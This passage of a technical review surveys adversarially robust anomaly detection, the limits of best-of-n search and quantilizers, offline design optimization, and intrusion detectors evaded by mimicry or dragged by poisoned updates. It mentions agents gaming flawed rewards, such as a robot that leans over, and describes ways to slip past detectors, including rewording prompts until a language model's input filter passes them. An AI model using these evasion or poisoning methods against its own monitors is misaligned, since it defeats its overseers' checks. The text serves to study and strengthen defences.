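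ALOE's result is the most disappointing because ALOE was trained against both kinds of attack. HAT was trained without outliers and still did better, except when only the normal images were attacked. A classifier that handles perturbed images well seems to be a better starting point than a detector trained on many attacked outliers.

### ATD and the trade-off between directions

ATD starts from that observation. It removes the final layer of a HAT network and uses the rest to turn each image into a list of features. A second, small network, the discriminator, then learns to separate the features of perturbed normal images from those of perturbed food photographs and from artificial features produced by a generator.

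The generator trains at the same time and learns to produce features that the discriminator classifies as normal. Azizmalayeri and colleagues hope that this covers a wider range of anomalies than any fixed collection. The generator produces features instead of images because features have fewer dimensions, which makes training easier. They do not perturb the generated features. The generator is already trained to find the discriminator's mistakes, and its output changes throughout training, so an extra attack could make training unstable.

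Most of the robustness seems to come from the HAT features. With an ordinarily trained feature extractor, the AUROC under the two-sided attack fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. With HAT features but no adversarial training of the discriminator, it was 51.1%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues use points on a plane to show that training against the two directions of attack moves the boundary in opposite ways. Perturbing the normal points during training moves it outwards, because every point that an attacker can reach from a normal point must count as normal. Perturbing the outliers moves it inwards for the same reason. A boundary can withstand both attacks if the two groups are far enough apart, but if they are closer than twice the attack radius, the regions an attacker can reach from each group overlap and no boundary can. ATD gives the perturbed food photographs an adjustable weight, and raising it protects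 against hidden anomalies but causes more false alarms.

### Outliers that resemble normal data

Detection depends heavily on the choice of training outliers. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) replaced the outliers used to train ALOE and ATD with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. Both methods became much worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

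Their explanation assumes that normal inputs follow the standard bell curve, that anomalies follow the same curve centred on 4, and that an attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers are also centred on 4, the best threshold is 2, and the attacker gets 6.7% of anomalies past it. If the training outliers are centred on 7, the detector puts the threshold at 3.5, and half of the anomalies get through. False alarms under attack fall only from 6.7% to 0.1%, so the overall error rises sharply. In more dimensions, the training outliers also need variety, because a detector trained only on outliers from one side may accept every anomaly on the other.

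RODEO therefore makes outliers that are close to the normal data. It needs a text label for the normal class, such as "screw". A language tool finds related labels such as "nail", and RODEO adds negative descriptions such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a normal image, and a diffusion model removes the noise while a second network steers the result towards one of the new labels. RODEO discards images that still look too much like the normal class and adversarially trains a classifier with the rest as an extra "outlier" class.

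The one-class test on CIFAR-10 treats each of the ten classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. RODEO's average AUROC was 87.4% without an attack. When both normal and anomalous images were attacked with a radius of 8/255, it was 70.2% under 1,000 steps of PGD and 69.3% under AutoAttack. A leading detector without adversarial training scored 98.3% on clean images and 0.0% under PGD. The certifiable one-class detector based on 1-Lipschitz networks scored 57.1% on clean images and 22.9% under PGD.

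RODEO's generated outliers contribute little to these CIFAR-10 figures, as a comparison with ordinary ImageNet photographs shows. Each cell gives the AUROC without an attack and then under two-sided PGD.

| Normal data | Radius | ImageNet outliers | RODEO's outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classes | 8/255 | 87.3%, 69.3% | 87.4%, 70.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 8/255 | 90.0%, 42.8% | 99.4%, 94.6% |
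| Head CT scans | 2/255 | 61.8%, 1.3% | 87.3%, 68.6% |
| Industrial products | 2/255 | 64.6%, 0.0% | 61.5%, 14.9% |

Generated outliers had little advantage over ImageNet photographs as training outliers for CIFAR-10, which the photographs already resemble. They made a very large difference for digits and CT scans, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Neither kind of outlier worked for industrial products, where a defect may be a small scratch and the label "broken screw" may not suggest the right one. Detectors without adversarial training reach 99.6% on the same products when nobody attacks them, so a factory with no adversary would lose a lot of detection performance by switching to RODEO.

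Mirzaei and colleagues also tested ATD on a harder task, in which six CIFAR-10 classes are normal and the other four are anomalies. ATD's AUROC was 49.0% even without an attack, against 79.6% for RODEO. Its 94.3% in the earlier table was for anomalies from other image collections, many of which look very different from CIFAR-10.

### Features that return to a stable point

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) proposes a detector called AROS that needs no outlier images. AROS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each normal class and samples artificial anomalies from the low-density regions. It then passes the features through a layer that changes them over simulated time according to a learned differential equation.

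The layer is meant to make normal inputs settle at one point and anomalies at another. If the equation near a resting point is dz/dt = −2z, where z is the distance from that point, a disturbance shrinks to 13.5% of its original size after one unit of time and to 1.8% after two. A perturbation that enters the layer should therefore fade before it affects the verdict. A final layer keeps the two resting points far apart.

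The stability theorem behind AROS is sound but local. It guarantees that small enough disturbances die out, but gives no bound on how small they must be. An attacker who changes an image by 8/255 may move its features far enough that they settle at the wrong point. The theorem also covers only the last stage of the network, which takes its features from an ordinary adversarially trained network. AROS therefore has no robustness certificate for images, and the evidence for its robustness comes from testing it against attacks.

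Mirzaei and Mathis compare detectors under 1,000 steps of PGD, at radii up to 8/255, attacking both normal and anomalous images. They report that AROS raises the AUROC under attack from 37.8% to 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, and from 29.0% to 67.0% with the roles reversed. The two datasets are hard to tell apart because both contain small photographs of similar subjects. Given Tramèr's audit of 14 detectors, a 42-point improvement is worth checking with a stronger attack. AROS also solves a differential equation inside the network, which may distort the gradients that PGD follows and so weaken the attack without making the detector safer.

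### Random noise and the attacks on it

ROSS, a detector by Stoica and colleagues, computes an existing novelty score for 25 noisy copies of an input and needs no retraining.

At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ROSS had AUROCs between 51% and 59%, depending on the underlying score and the direction of attack. Without ROSS, the same scores had AUROCs between 3% and 36%. The gain is large, but the result is barely above chance (50%). On CIFAR-100, ROSS reached only 38% to 45%, which is below chance.

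The amount of noise explains much of this. The table shows one version of ROSS on CIFAR-10 under an attack that raises the score marking an image as normal.

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, anomalies attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

With heavy noise, the detector hardly responds to the image, which leaves an attacker little to exploit but also makes the detector of little use. The smoothing certificate does not help at a radius of 8/255, because changing every value by that much moves an image more than 17 standard deviations of the noise that ROSS normally uses.

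The attacks in the main experiments also follow the gradient of the underlying score at the current image without added noise, although ROSS evaluates each image using 25 noisy copies. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws of the noise, so that each step helps against typical noise. Stoica and colleagues report one such test, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with five samples, in which the averaged attack was weaker than the plain one and left the AUROC about three points higher. They argue that averaging helps only against much heavier noise, and that the plain attack is often the strongest one against ROSS.

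That may be true, but the test does not establish it. An attacker who knows about the noise can always submit the images the plain attack found, so the best adaptive attack cannot be weaker than the plain one. A weaker result means the adaptive search did not find the best perturbation, perhaps because five samples give a poor estimate of the gradient. An attack with many more samples, started from the plain attack's images, would be more informative.

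### What an attack result proves

Anyone with the detector can check a successful attack by confirming that the change to the image is within the radius and that the detector gives the wrong verdict. They do not need to trust the attacker's method. But one successful attack does not prove that the underlying idea is hopeless. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier failed almost completely before adaptive training and caught nearly half of the attacks afterwards.

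A failed attack gives only an upper limit on a detector's worst-case AUROC. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC is close to its upper limit, but ATD, RODEO and AROS have no guaranteed AUROC, so a new attack could in principle reduce theirs to zero.

A failed attack is better evidence of a detector's robustness when researchers have checked that the attack was strong. Azizmalayeri and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps until the results stopped changing, which took about 10 steps for HAT and OSAD and 50 for ATD, and then used 100 steps on ATD. AutoAttack reduced ATD's two-sided AUROC only from 69.3% to 68.8%. The researchers also tested ATD on perturbations created with seven other detectors. If these had worked better than direct attacks on ATD, its gradients would have been misleading. They worked much less well, leaving an AUROC of at least 86.5%.

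RODEO's results under three strong attacks also agree to within about a point on CIFAR-10. This is reassuring, but less so than agreement between independent tests would be, because the attacks rely heavily on the same gradients. A defence that makes one of them fail may make the others fail too.

It also matters who runs the attacks. Designers have little reason to keep looking for a stronger attack once their own detector survives, and outsiders have more reason to continue. The retest of ALOE, ATOM and OSAD was valuable partly because another team did it. The comparisons that favour the newer detectors are less independent. ATD and *RODEO* share three authors, and *RODEO*'s first author later wrote the AROS paper with Mathis.

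Published results for ALOE and ATOM conflict when CIFAR-10 is the normal data. For ALOE, Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that AUROC falls from 84.3% to 28.7% under attack, while Mirzaei and colleagues report a fall from 97.8% to 5.0%. For ATOM, the first team reports a fall from 98.3% to 6.7%, and the second from 82.7% to 24.4%. The second team's two results appear to be swapped, since the CIFAR-100 figures in the two papers roughly agree. Both papers report that ALOE and ATOM perform far worse than ATD under attack, but they differ on which of the two is more robust on CIFAR-10.

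## Search without a distance limit

A bounded attacker can make only slight changes to an existing input. An attacker who can submit anything has a simpler option and can produce many candidates, then keep one that passes.

### Trying until one passes

Suppose that a detector misses 5% of the anomalies from some source, and that each candidate passes or fails independently of the others. The probability that the detector flags all of 100 candidates is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so at least one passes with probability 99.4%. A lower miss rate raises the number of candidates needed only in proportion:

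| Share of anomalies missed | Candidates for a 50% chance that one passes | Candidates for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 693,000 | about 4.6 million |

A miss rate of one in a million would look excellent on any benchmark, but generating a few million candidates often takes little compute. Attackers can also reword a prompt until it gets past a language model's input filter.

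The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent and that being flagged has no consequences for the opponent. If the candidates are near copies of one another, they may all fail together, making 100 tries hardly better than one. If the operator blocks an account after its first flag, each account gives the opponent a 5% chance of success. But an opponent who has a copy of the detector can run all the tries in private and submit only a candidate that passes.

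### Limiting the search

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the probability that a search returns a harmful output. Suppose a search draws n candidates from the normal source, where harmful outputs occur with probability p, and keeps one. The one it keeps can be harmful only if at least one of the n is, which has probability at most np. With p = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the limit is 10%. The exact probability that at least one candidate is harmful is 9.5%, so a search that always prefers harmful outputs nearly reaches the limit.

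This holds for any search whose output density is at most n times the normal density everywhere, because summing the density over the harmful outputs gives at most n times their normal probability. Best-of-n sampling meets this condition.

The limit holds even if the score is wrong in the worst possible way, because it comes entirely from how weak the search is. Adding a detector lowers the limit by a constant factor. If the detector misses 5% of the harmful outputs, the harmful outputs that pass have a normal probability of 0.000005, and 1,000 candidates produce one with probability at most 0.5%. The limit then reaches 100% at 200,000 candidates instead of 10,000, so the designer can search twenty times as many candidates for the same limit on risk, but still has to cap the number.

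A limit on the average departure from normal is much weaker than a limit on the largest departure. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives log(n) − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model. For n = 1,000, the bound is 5.9. A different search with the same divergence could concentrate all of it on the harmful outputs and produce them about 71% of the time, compared with 10% for best-of-n. The optimizer that Cohen and colleagues studied has a limit on the average departure.

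### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based an agent design on the stronger limit and presented it at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, ranks them by expected usefulness, and picks at random from the top share q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, however harm is measured. For q = 0.01, the factor is 100.

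Among all strategies with this guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest expected usefulness. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost function, including one that is nonzero for only a single action, so no strategy can raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. The quantilizer does best within this limit because it raises the probabilities of the most useful actions by the full factor, in order of usefulness, until they sum to 1.

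*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick from the whole heap, or from a good-sized part of it, is very likely safe, while a strong optimizer might end up choosing only among bad apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. I think this is the main difficulty, since the designer has to know that harm is rare enough under the base distribution that its probability stays low when multiplied by 1/q.

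The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. Suppose a system makes twenty yes/no choices that people would each make by a coin toss, and it applies q = 0.5 to each choice separately. The top half of two equally likely options is a single option, so the system always picks the one it ranks higher. It can therefore produce, every time, a sequence that people would produce about once in a million tries. Applying q = 0.5 to the whole sequence would at most double the probability of any particular sequence, but the system would then have to plan all twenty choices together.

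*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is useful. It splits an action's true value into a stated reward, which the system can compute, and a part hidden from the system. If the hidden part can be very bad but never very good, quantilizers give the best guarantee of any strategy. If it can also be very good, there may be no guarantee, because benefits that the quantilizer discards may have offset the losses in ordinary behaviour.

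Carey also shows that a penalty cannot replace the limit. A system might choose the one action with the highest weighted sum of stated reward and resemblance to human behaviour. When actions vary continuously, the base distribution gives any single action a probability of zero, so the chosen action is infinitely more likely than under that distribution and its hidden cost has no bound.

He tested quantilizers on three computer games with a deliberately flawed reward. In one, the goal was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize the reward leaned forward and fell over. Full optimization exploited the flaw in all three games, and quantilizers beat it in all three. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the hopping game, clearly beat plain imitation of the human players. In the other two games, quantilizers did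 somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers had few examples to learn from, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises a broader objection about cost.

The 2025 paper argues that weakening an agent's optimization restricts its planning everywhere, including where the stated reward is accurate, and that the safety gained is unlikely to justify this restriction.

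### Images evolved to look familiar

Most experiments with free search set no distance limit. In an early example, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images to maximize a classifier's confidence. Their algorithm kept the best image so far for each class, mutated a randomly chosen one, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the mutant scored higher. Low confidence is a common novelty score, so this was also a search for inputs that a confidence-based detector would not flag.

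Evolved images that looked nothing like digits reached a median confidence of 99.99% on a classifier of handwritten digits within 200 generations. A classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs was harder to fool when evolution changed individual pixels. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, though 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. When evolution instead changed small networks that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations. The way a search represents its candidates can matter more than how long it runs.

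Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the classifiers with the evolved images as an extra class. This did not help on digits, where evolution still found new images with 99.99% confidence after each of 15 rounds. By the last round, a quarter of the training images were fooling images. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 patterns from an unrelated website in the extra class, so it had learned something general about such patterns. But the new search used the same kind of pattern as the old one, and a search with another representation might have found images that the network classified with higher confidence.

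### Designs that fool a model

Engineers who design proteins, materials or robots face a similar problem, even though they have no opponent. They train a model on past measurements to predict how well a new design will perform, then search for the design with the highest predicted performance. Researchers call this offline model-based optimization when the engineers cannot take new measurements during the search.

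Even if a model's errors are unbiased, the candidate it scores highest will, on average, be worse than predicted. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that if the errors average zero and are no more spread out than a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winner among N candidates is over-predicted by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. That is 5.3σ for a thousand candidates and 7.4σ for a million, so the bound grows slowly with the size of the search. But a model's errors are usually far larger away from its training data. A model can predict nearly every design perfectly and still give the highest score to the worst one, so high average accuracy does not prevent a bad choice.

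Ma and Zhao also find the np limit here. If a model badly over-predicts one candidate in 10,000, the chance that the winner among 1,000 candidates is one of these can reach about 10%, and they construct a case where it is of this order.

More data of the same kind may not help either. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) review a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm can learn these functions accurately on average from samples, and can easily minimize a function it already knows. But no algorithm with a practical number of samples can reliably find a point whose value is much less than one half above the minimum, because the samples hardly ever reveal where the minimum lies.

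However, a model that is accurate along the path of the search is enough to get close to the minimum. If the model's gradients are off by at most 0.01 at every step, the true gradients are at most 1 in size, and the space is 1 across, then 10,000 steps of gradient descent get within about 0.02 of the minimum. This explains why designers try to keep the search near the data, but they would need new measurements to confirm that the model is accurate along the path.

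### Penalties for leaving the data

CbAS, the method in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019), fits a generative model to the training designs and uses it as a typicality model. It then samples from that model conditional on a high predicted property. It approaches this condition in stages and gives less weight to samples that have low probability under the original model.

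In principle, CbAS has the same guarantee as a quantilizer. If a share P of the generative model's designs meets the condition, conditioning on it makes no design more than 1/P times as likely. But Brookes and colleagues expect P to be extremely small in any design problem worth solving, which would make the limit too high to be useful.

They tested CbAS on protein fluorescence. Since they could not synthesize every proposed protein, they fitted one model to real measurements and treated its output as the truth. They trained predictors on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth and allowed each method 10,000 candidates. The three methods without a typicality model raised the predictions while moving into regions where the predictions were wrong. With all three kinds of predictor, CbAS found the brightest proteins according to the simulated truth.

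Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, change the predictor instead, much as adversarial training changes detectors. At each training step, their method, COMs, runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from a known design to find one the model overrates. It then lowers the model's prediction for that design and raises its predictions for the real data. If this penalty is too weak, the model still overrates strange designs, but if it is too strong, the search stays within the known data.

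COMs averaged 0.985 over seven tasks, against 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary model. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the model does not, on average, overestimate the value of the designs the search reaches, given several assumptions and a strong enough penalty. It applies only to searches with no more steps than were used in training, so it too depends on a limited search.

### How far the penalties helped

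Qian and colleagues compare 25 methods on five tasks, using both their own runs and published results. Each method proposes 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one, scaled so that 0 and 1 are the worst and best values in the full benchmark data. The table shows four methods and the best design in the training data.

| Method | Ant robot | D'Kitty robot | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters | Average rank |
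|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| CbAS | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.421 | 0.921 | 0.630 | 16.7 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

On the two robot tasks, gradient ascent ended with designs worse than the best one it started with, and both penalties prevented this. On the other three tasks, the penalties made the results slightly worse. The 8-letter DNA task has only 65,536 possible sequences, and the training data cover half of them, so a search had little room to move far from the data.

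Of the ten methods that Qian and colleagues list as modifying the predictor to control its errors, five ranked above plain gradient ascent overall and five ranked below it. An evolutionary search with no penalty had the highest average on the ant robot, at 1.71, although its results varied widely from run to run. Penalties therefore help a good deal when the ordinary search fails, but they are not a general improvement.

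Qian and colleagues propose UGTL, which links measured designs into chains that move in small steps towards better scores. It trains a diffusion model on these chains and uses the model to extend them. UGTL has the best average rank, though they present the link between their theorem and the method as motivation, not proof.

### Failures inside the accepted region

A search that a penalty keeps near the data can still find bad designs there. One task used by Trabucco and colleagues was to choose the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot. The best training example scored 1.0, and gradient ascent with no penalty scored 1.035. CbAS scored only 0.141, although it had stayed close to what its generative model treated as typical. Trabucco and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of modelling high-dimensional designs, which would mean that the region the model treated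 as typical was itself wrong.

The digit classifiers of Nguyen and colleagues failed in a similar way. Each round of retraining made them reject the old fooling images, but evolution found others among the images they still accepted. In the best-of-N test by Yu and colleagues, the novelty penalty slowed the decline on BigBench-Hard but did not stop it.

The design benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such failures. A method that proposes 127 useless designs and one excellent one gets an excellent score. This suits a laboratory that will test all 128, but for a system that acts on its first choice, the relevant measure is how often that choice is bad. *Embedded Agency* adds that some failures appear only under stronger optimization, so a penalty that works for 50 gradient steps may fail under a far more capable search.

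Ma and Zhao recommend testing the candidates that a search selects instead of random ones. The designer repeatedly draws a fresh pool, uses the model to pick a winner and measures only the winner. If 59 winners in a row turn out as good as predicted, the designer can be 95% confident that the model's choices fail less than 5% of the time. Getting the same guarantee from random candidates takes more measurements as the pool grows, roughly 20,000 for pools of 1,000. The result no longer holds once the designer retrains the model or changes the search, and it assumes that nobody adjusts the candidates in response to the test.

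*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) gives a range for each design that is guaranteed to contain its true value with a chosen probability, even though the search picked the design using a model trained on the same data. The method works with any predictor because it weights each past measurement by how much more likely the search is to propose that design than the original data source was to produce it. When a search concentrates on designs that the data source almost never produced, the weights become extreme and the range can grow until it includes every possible value.

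## Detectors in use: intrusion detection and detectors that update themselves

Intrusion detection has the longest record of opponents who deliberately make their behaviour look normal. Around 2000, many proposed detectors monitored a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. A typical detector recorded every sequence of six consecutive calls that the program made in normal use, then counted any new sequences that appeared later. An intruder who took over a mail program would usually make it do things that mail programs don't do.

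### Intrusions shaped to look normal

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, modified an existing attack so that it still did its harm but raised no alarm in pH, a detector of this kind. The detector accepts any sequence made of familiar short runs, including many that the program would never produce. An intruder needs only one accepted sequence that contains the harmful actions, and can search for it privately with a copy of the detector. The record of normal behaviour is also hard to keep secret, because the same software behaves much the same on every machine.

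Nearly all such detectors also ignored the details of each call, such as which file a program opened, so harmless and harmful requests could leave the same record. This is an observation defect in Qian's sense.

Wagner and Soto tested one detector, which they chose mainly because its full source code was available. They assumed that the intruder had already taken control of the program unnoticed. A more precise record of normal behaviour would leave attackers fewer ways to disguise an attack. Wagner and Soto expected that if a detector with this weakness became popular, attackers would build the evasion into their standard tools.

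Network detectors have to keep up with heavy traffic, so they typically use simple statistics, such as how often each byte value occurs. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) proved that finding the disguise for a given attack that best matches normal traffic under such a detector is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm solves every case unless P equals NP.

This gives a defender little protection. An attacker needs only a disguise that scores below the threshold, not the best one. Fogla and Lee showed how to translate the problem into standard forms, so that good existing solvers can find near-optimal disguises. A simple step-by-step search finds approximate ones. Some attacks are hard to disguise because the part that exploits the victim's software may already look too strange. A defender can use the same methods to find a detector's weak points and tighten it.

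### Why operators still rely on rules

The best-known network detection systems, Snort and Suricata, match traffic against patterns of known attacks. According to *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), new attacks have historically gone hours to weeks without a pattern. Anomaly detection should fill that gap, but operators rarely rely on it alone.

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave the standard explanation for why academic intrusion detectors rarely carry over to real traffic. These detectors are built on a closed-world assumption, meaning that the data used to build them represent everything they will encounter, but real traffic is far more varied than any benchmark. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) summarizes the same point.

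Another reason is that attacks are rare. Suppose a network handles a million connections a day, and ten of them are attacks. A detector that catches all ten at a false-positive rate of 1% raises about 10,010 alarms, and only about one in a thousand is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Setting the threshold to reach that rate also widens the range of traffic the detector accepts, which makes attacks easier to disguise.

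The situation seems to have changed little. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* still describes a gap between academic prototypes and production systems. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports a general consensus over the past decade that good data for evaluating detectors were lacking. People still write detection rules by hand, and *How It's Made* (2026) gives the first academic account of how they do it, including how much the work depends on the test data they have.

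Language models have not replaced the rules either. In interviews with 25 practitioners from security operations centres, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that most valued language models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection. All this evidence is indirect, because neither interviews nor a study of rule-writing measures how many organizations run anomaly detectors.

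### Dragging a detector that learns

Normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use, so many detectors keep learning from the traffic they monitor. An opponent can then change the detector instead of the attack. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an opponent can shift one simple detector. It averages the normal inputs to get a centre and flags anything farther than a radius r from it. The opponent sends inputs that lie just inside the accepted region, on the side of the intended attack. The detector accepts them as normal and includes them in the average, so the centre moves towards the attack until the attack is accepted.

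If the detector starts with n inputs and never discards any, i poisoned inputs move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it keeps a fixed window of n inputs, i poisoned inputs move the centre by i/n radii. The table shows how many poisoned inputs an opponent needs to move the centre when n is 1,000 and the opponent supplies all the new data.

| Distance the centre must move | Detector that never forgets | Detector with a fixed window |
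|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

A detector with unlimited memory protects well against attacks that look very strange, but it can hardly adapt and is little help against attacks that are already close to normal. Kloft and Laskov used web requests recorded at a research institute and 20 kinds of real attack. The typical distance of each attack from the accepted region was less than 0.18 radii. Against a detector with a window of 250 requests, an opponent who supplied all the new data succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the window, or fewer than 90 requests.

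The opponent can move the centre much less if most of the traffic comes from other people. Suppose the opponent sends a share ν of the inputs and the centre has moved D radii. Each poisoned input pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, and each normal input pulls it back by D/n on average. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the centre never moves more than ν/(1 − ν) radii on average, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the traffic, that limit is 0.053 radii. To succeed, the 20 attacks would have needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. That share is hard to reach on a busy site but may be easy on a quiet one.

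This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all normal inputs. In fact, as the centre moves, normal inputs on the far side fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a false-positive budget α. If the detector starts to flag more than a share α of normal inputs, the operator restores an earlier version and switches off the updates. The limit on the average movement becomes

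(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν at 5%, a budget of 0.5% gives 0.058 radii, which rules out all the attacks except perhaps the closest one. A budget of 10% gives 0.17 radii and no longer rules out 14 of the 20 attacks. The formulas agreed well with a simulation of one attack. They predicted a critical traffic share of 15.2%, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

The theorem assumes that normal data do not change, although the detector is updated precisely because they do. It also requires the operator to know the false-positive rate. The researchers could measure this rate on requests they knew to be normal, but an operator watching live traffic usually has no requests labeled as normal.

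### A memory that fills with normal data

An updating detector can also go wrong without an opponent. Some recent detectors store inputs they have judged anomalous and give higher novelty scores to new inputs that resemble them. After each batch, they store a fixed share of its inputs, the ones that look most anomalous. If a batch has no anomalies, they still store that share, which then consists of normal inputs. Similar normal inputs then look more anomalous and are more likely to be stored too.

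Vishnu Bindu Balachandran analyses this loop in the July 2026 preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Let ρ be the share of the memory that is really normal data. In Balachandran's measurements, the chance that the next admitted input is normal fits a straight line, a + bρ, where b measures the feedback. The memory settles where this chance equals ρ, which gives

ρ = a/(1 − b).

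When 10% of the stream is anomalous, the fitted values are a = 0.17 and b = 0.77. Without feedback, 17% of the memory would be normal data, but with feedback the formula gives 74%. When only 1% is anomalous, a is 0.94, so the memory is almost all normal data even without feedback. This design therefore works worst when anomalies are rare, which is the usual case in practice.

The tests covered 96 combinations of network features and data, including images, text and documents. When anomalies arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, updating lowered the detector's AUROC by an average of 16.3 percentage points. In a rerun with new random seeds, the drop was 11.4 points. Detectors that instead keep a memory of normal inputs lost only 2.6 points.

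Balachandran's remedy is to compare each candidate for the memory with a fixed reserve of normal inputs collected before deployment, and to admit only those that look stranger than all but about 0.6% of the reserve. With batches of 64 inputs and a reserve of 1,500, this admits at most 0.62 normal inputs per batch on average. Because the rule doesn't depend on the memory, the bound holds whatever the memory already contains. It also holds against an opponent who chooses the anomalies, because only normal inputs can be admitted wrongly and the opponent doesn't control those. In the main tests, normal data never exceeded 11.1% of the memory, compared with over 90% without the rule.

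The proof limits the number of normal inputs wrongly admitted to the memory, which is weaker than limiting their share of it. If 1% of inputs are anomalies, a batch of 64 contains 0.64 of them on average. Even if the rule admits every anomaly, the bound allows about half of the memory to be normal data.

The protected memory also gave no measurable improvement in detection. The full system caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer anomalies than a detector that ignored the memory, though it also flagged fewer normal inputs. In these tests, the safest way to update the memory was no better than not updating it. All of this is one author's work, and the code is promised only once a journal accepts the paper. Balachandran notes that nobody has yet tested the theory on fraud or intrusion data.

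### Drift and contamination can look identical

A detector that never updates can raise more false alarms as normal data drifts. In the same tests, drift caused thresholds set on training data to flag 19.4% of later normal inputs instead of the intended 10%. An operator could reset the threshold from the unlabelled stream, but Balachandran proves that this has a drawback.

Suppose the old threshold flagged 10% of normal inputs, and the stream now contains more high scores. One possible cause is that normal data have drifted and there are no anomalies. Another is that normal data are unchanged and 5% of the stream consists of anomalies whose scores are distributed exactly like the top 10% of normal scores. Drift can produce the same stream as these anomalies, in which case a procedure without labels must choose its threshold the same way for both.

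In either world, the share of inputs above the old threshold is 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%. If the cause is drift, all of these inputs are normal, and the operator must raise the threshold until only 10% of the stream exceeds it. That flags 10/14.5, or 69%, of the inputs that were above the old threshold. If the cause is contamination, the anomalies are spread in the same way above the old threshold, so the new one catches only 69% of them. For a share π of anomalies and a false-positive rate α, the ceiling on detection is

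α / (π + α(1 − π)).

At α = 10%, it is 92% when 1% of the stream is anomalous and 53% when 10% is anomalous. A designer with labels could keep the old threshold when the stream is contaminated and catch every anomaly.

The proof is short and does not depend on the experiments. It uses an old statistical technique, choosing a pair of cases that cannot be told apart, and the preprint claims only this application and its formula as new. A detector may not reach the 69% ceiling. These anomalies all score in the top tenth, and an opponent who can imitate more ordinary inputs will do better. In the preprint's mimicry test, detection fell almost to zero.

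The theorem also shows a weakness in Kloft and Laskov's limit on false positives. A sudden rise in alarms may mean that poisoning has moved the detector, that normal traffic has changed, or that a real attack is under way. It may be impossible to tell which from the unlabelled stream alone, so someone has to investigate at least some of the inputs.

### What records from the field leave out

Field records have an advantage over benchmarks because they involve real opponents with something to gain. Analysts label alarms as they investigate them, so an operator can measure fairly well what share of the alarms is genuine. But these labels cover only the inputs that the detector flagged.

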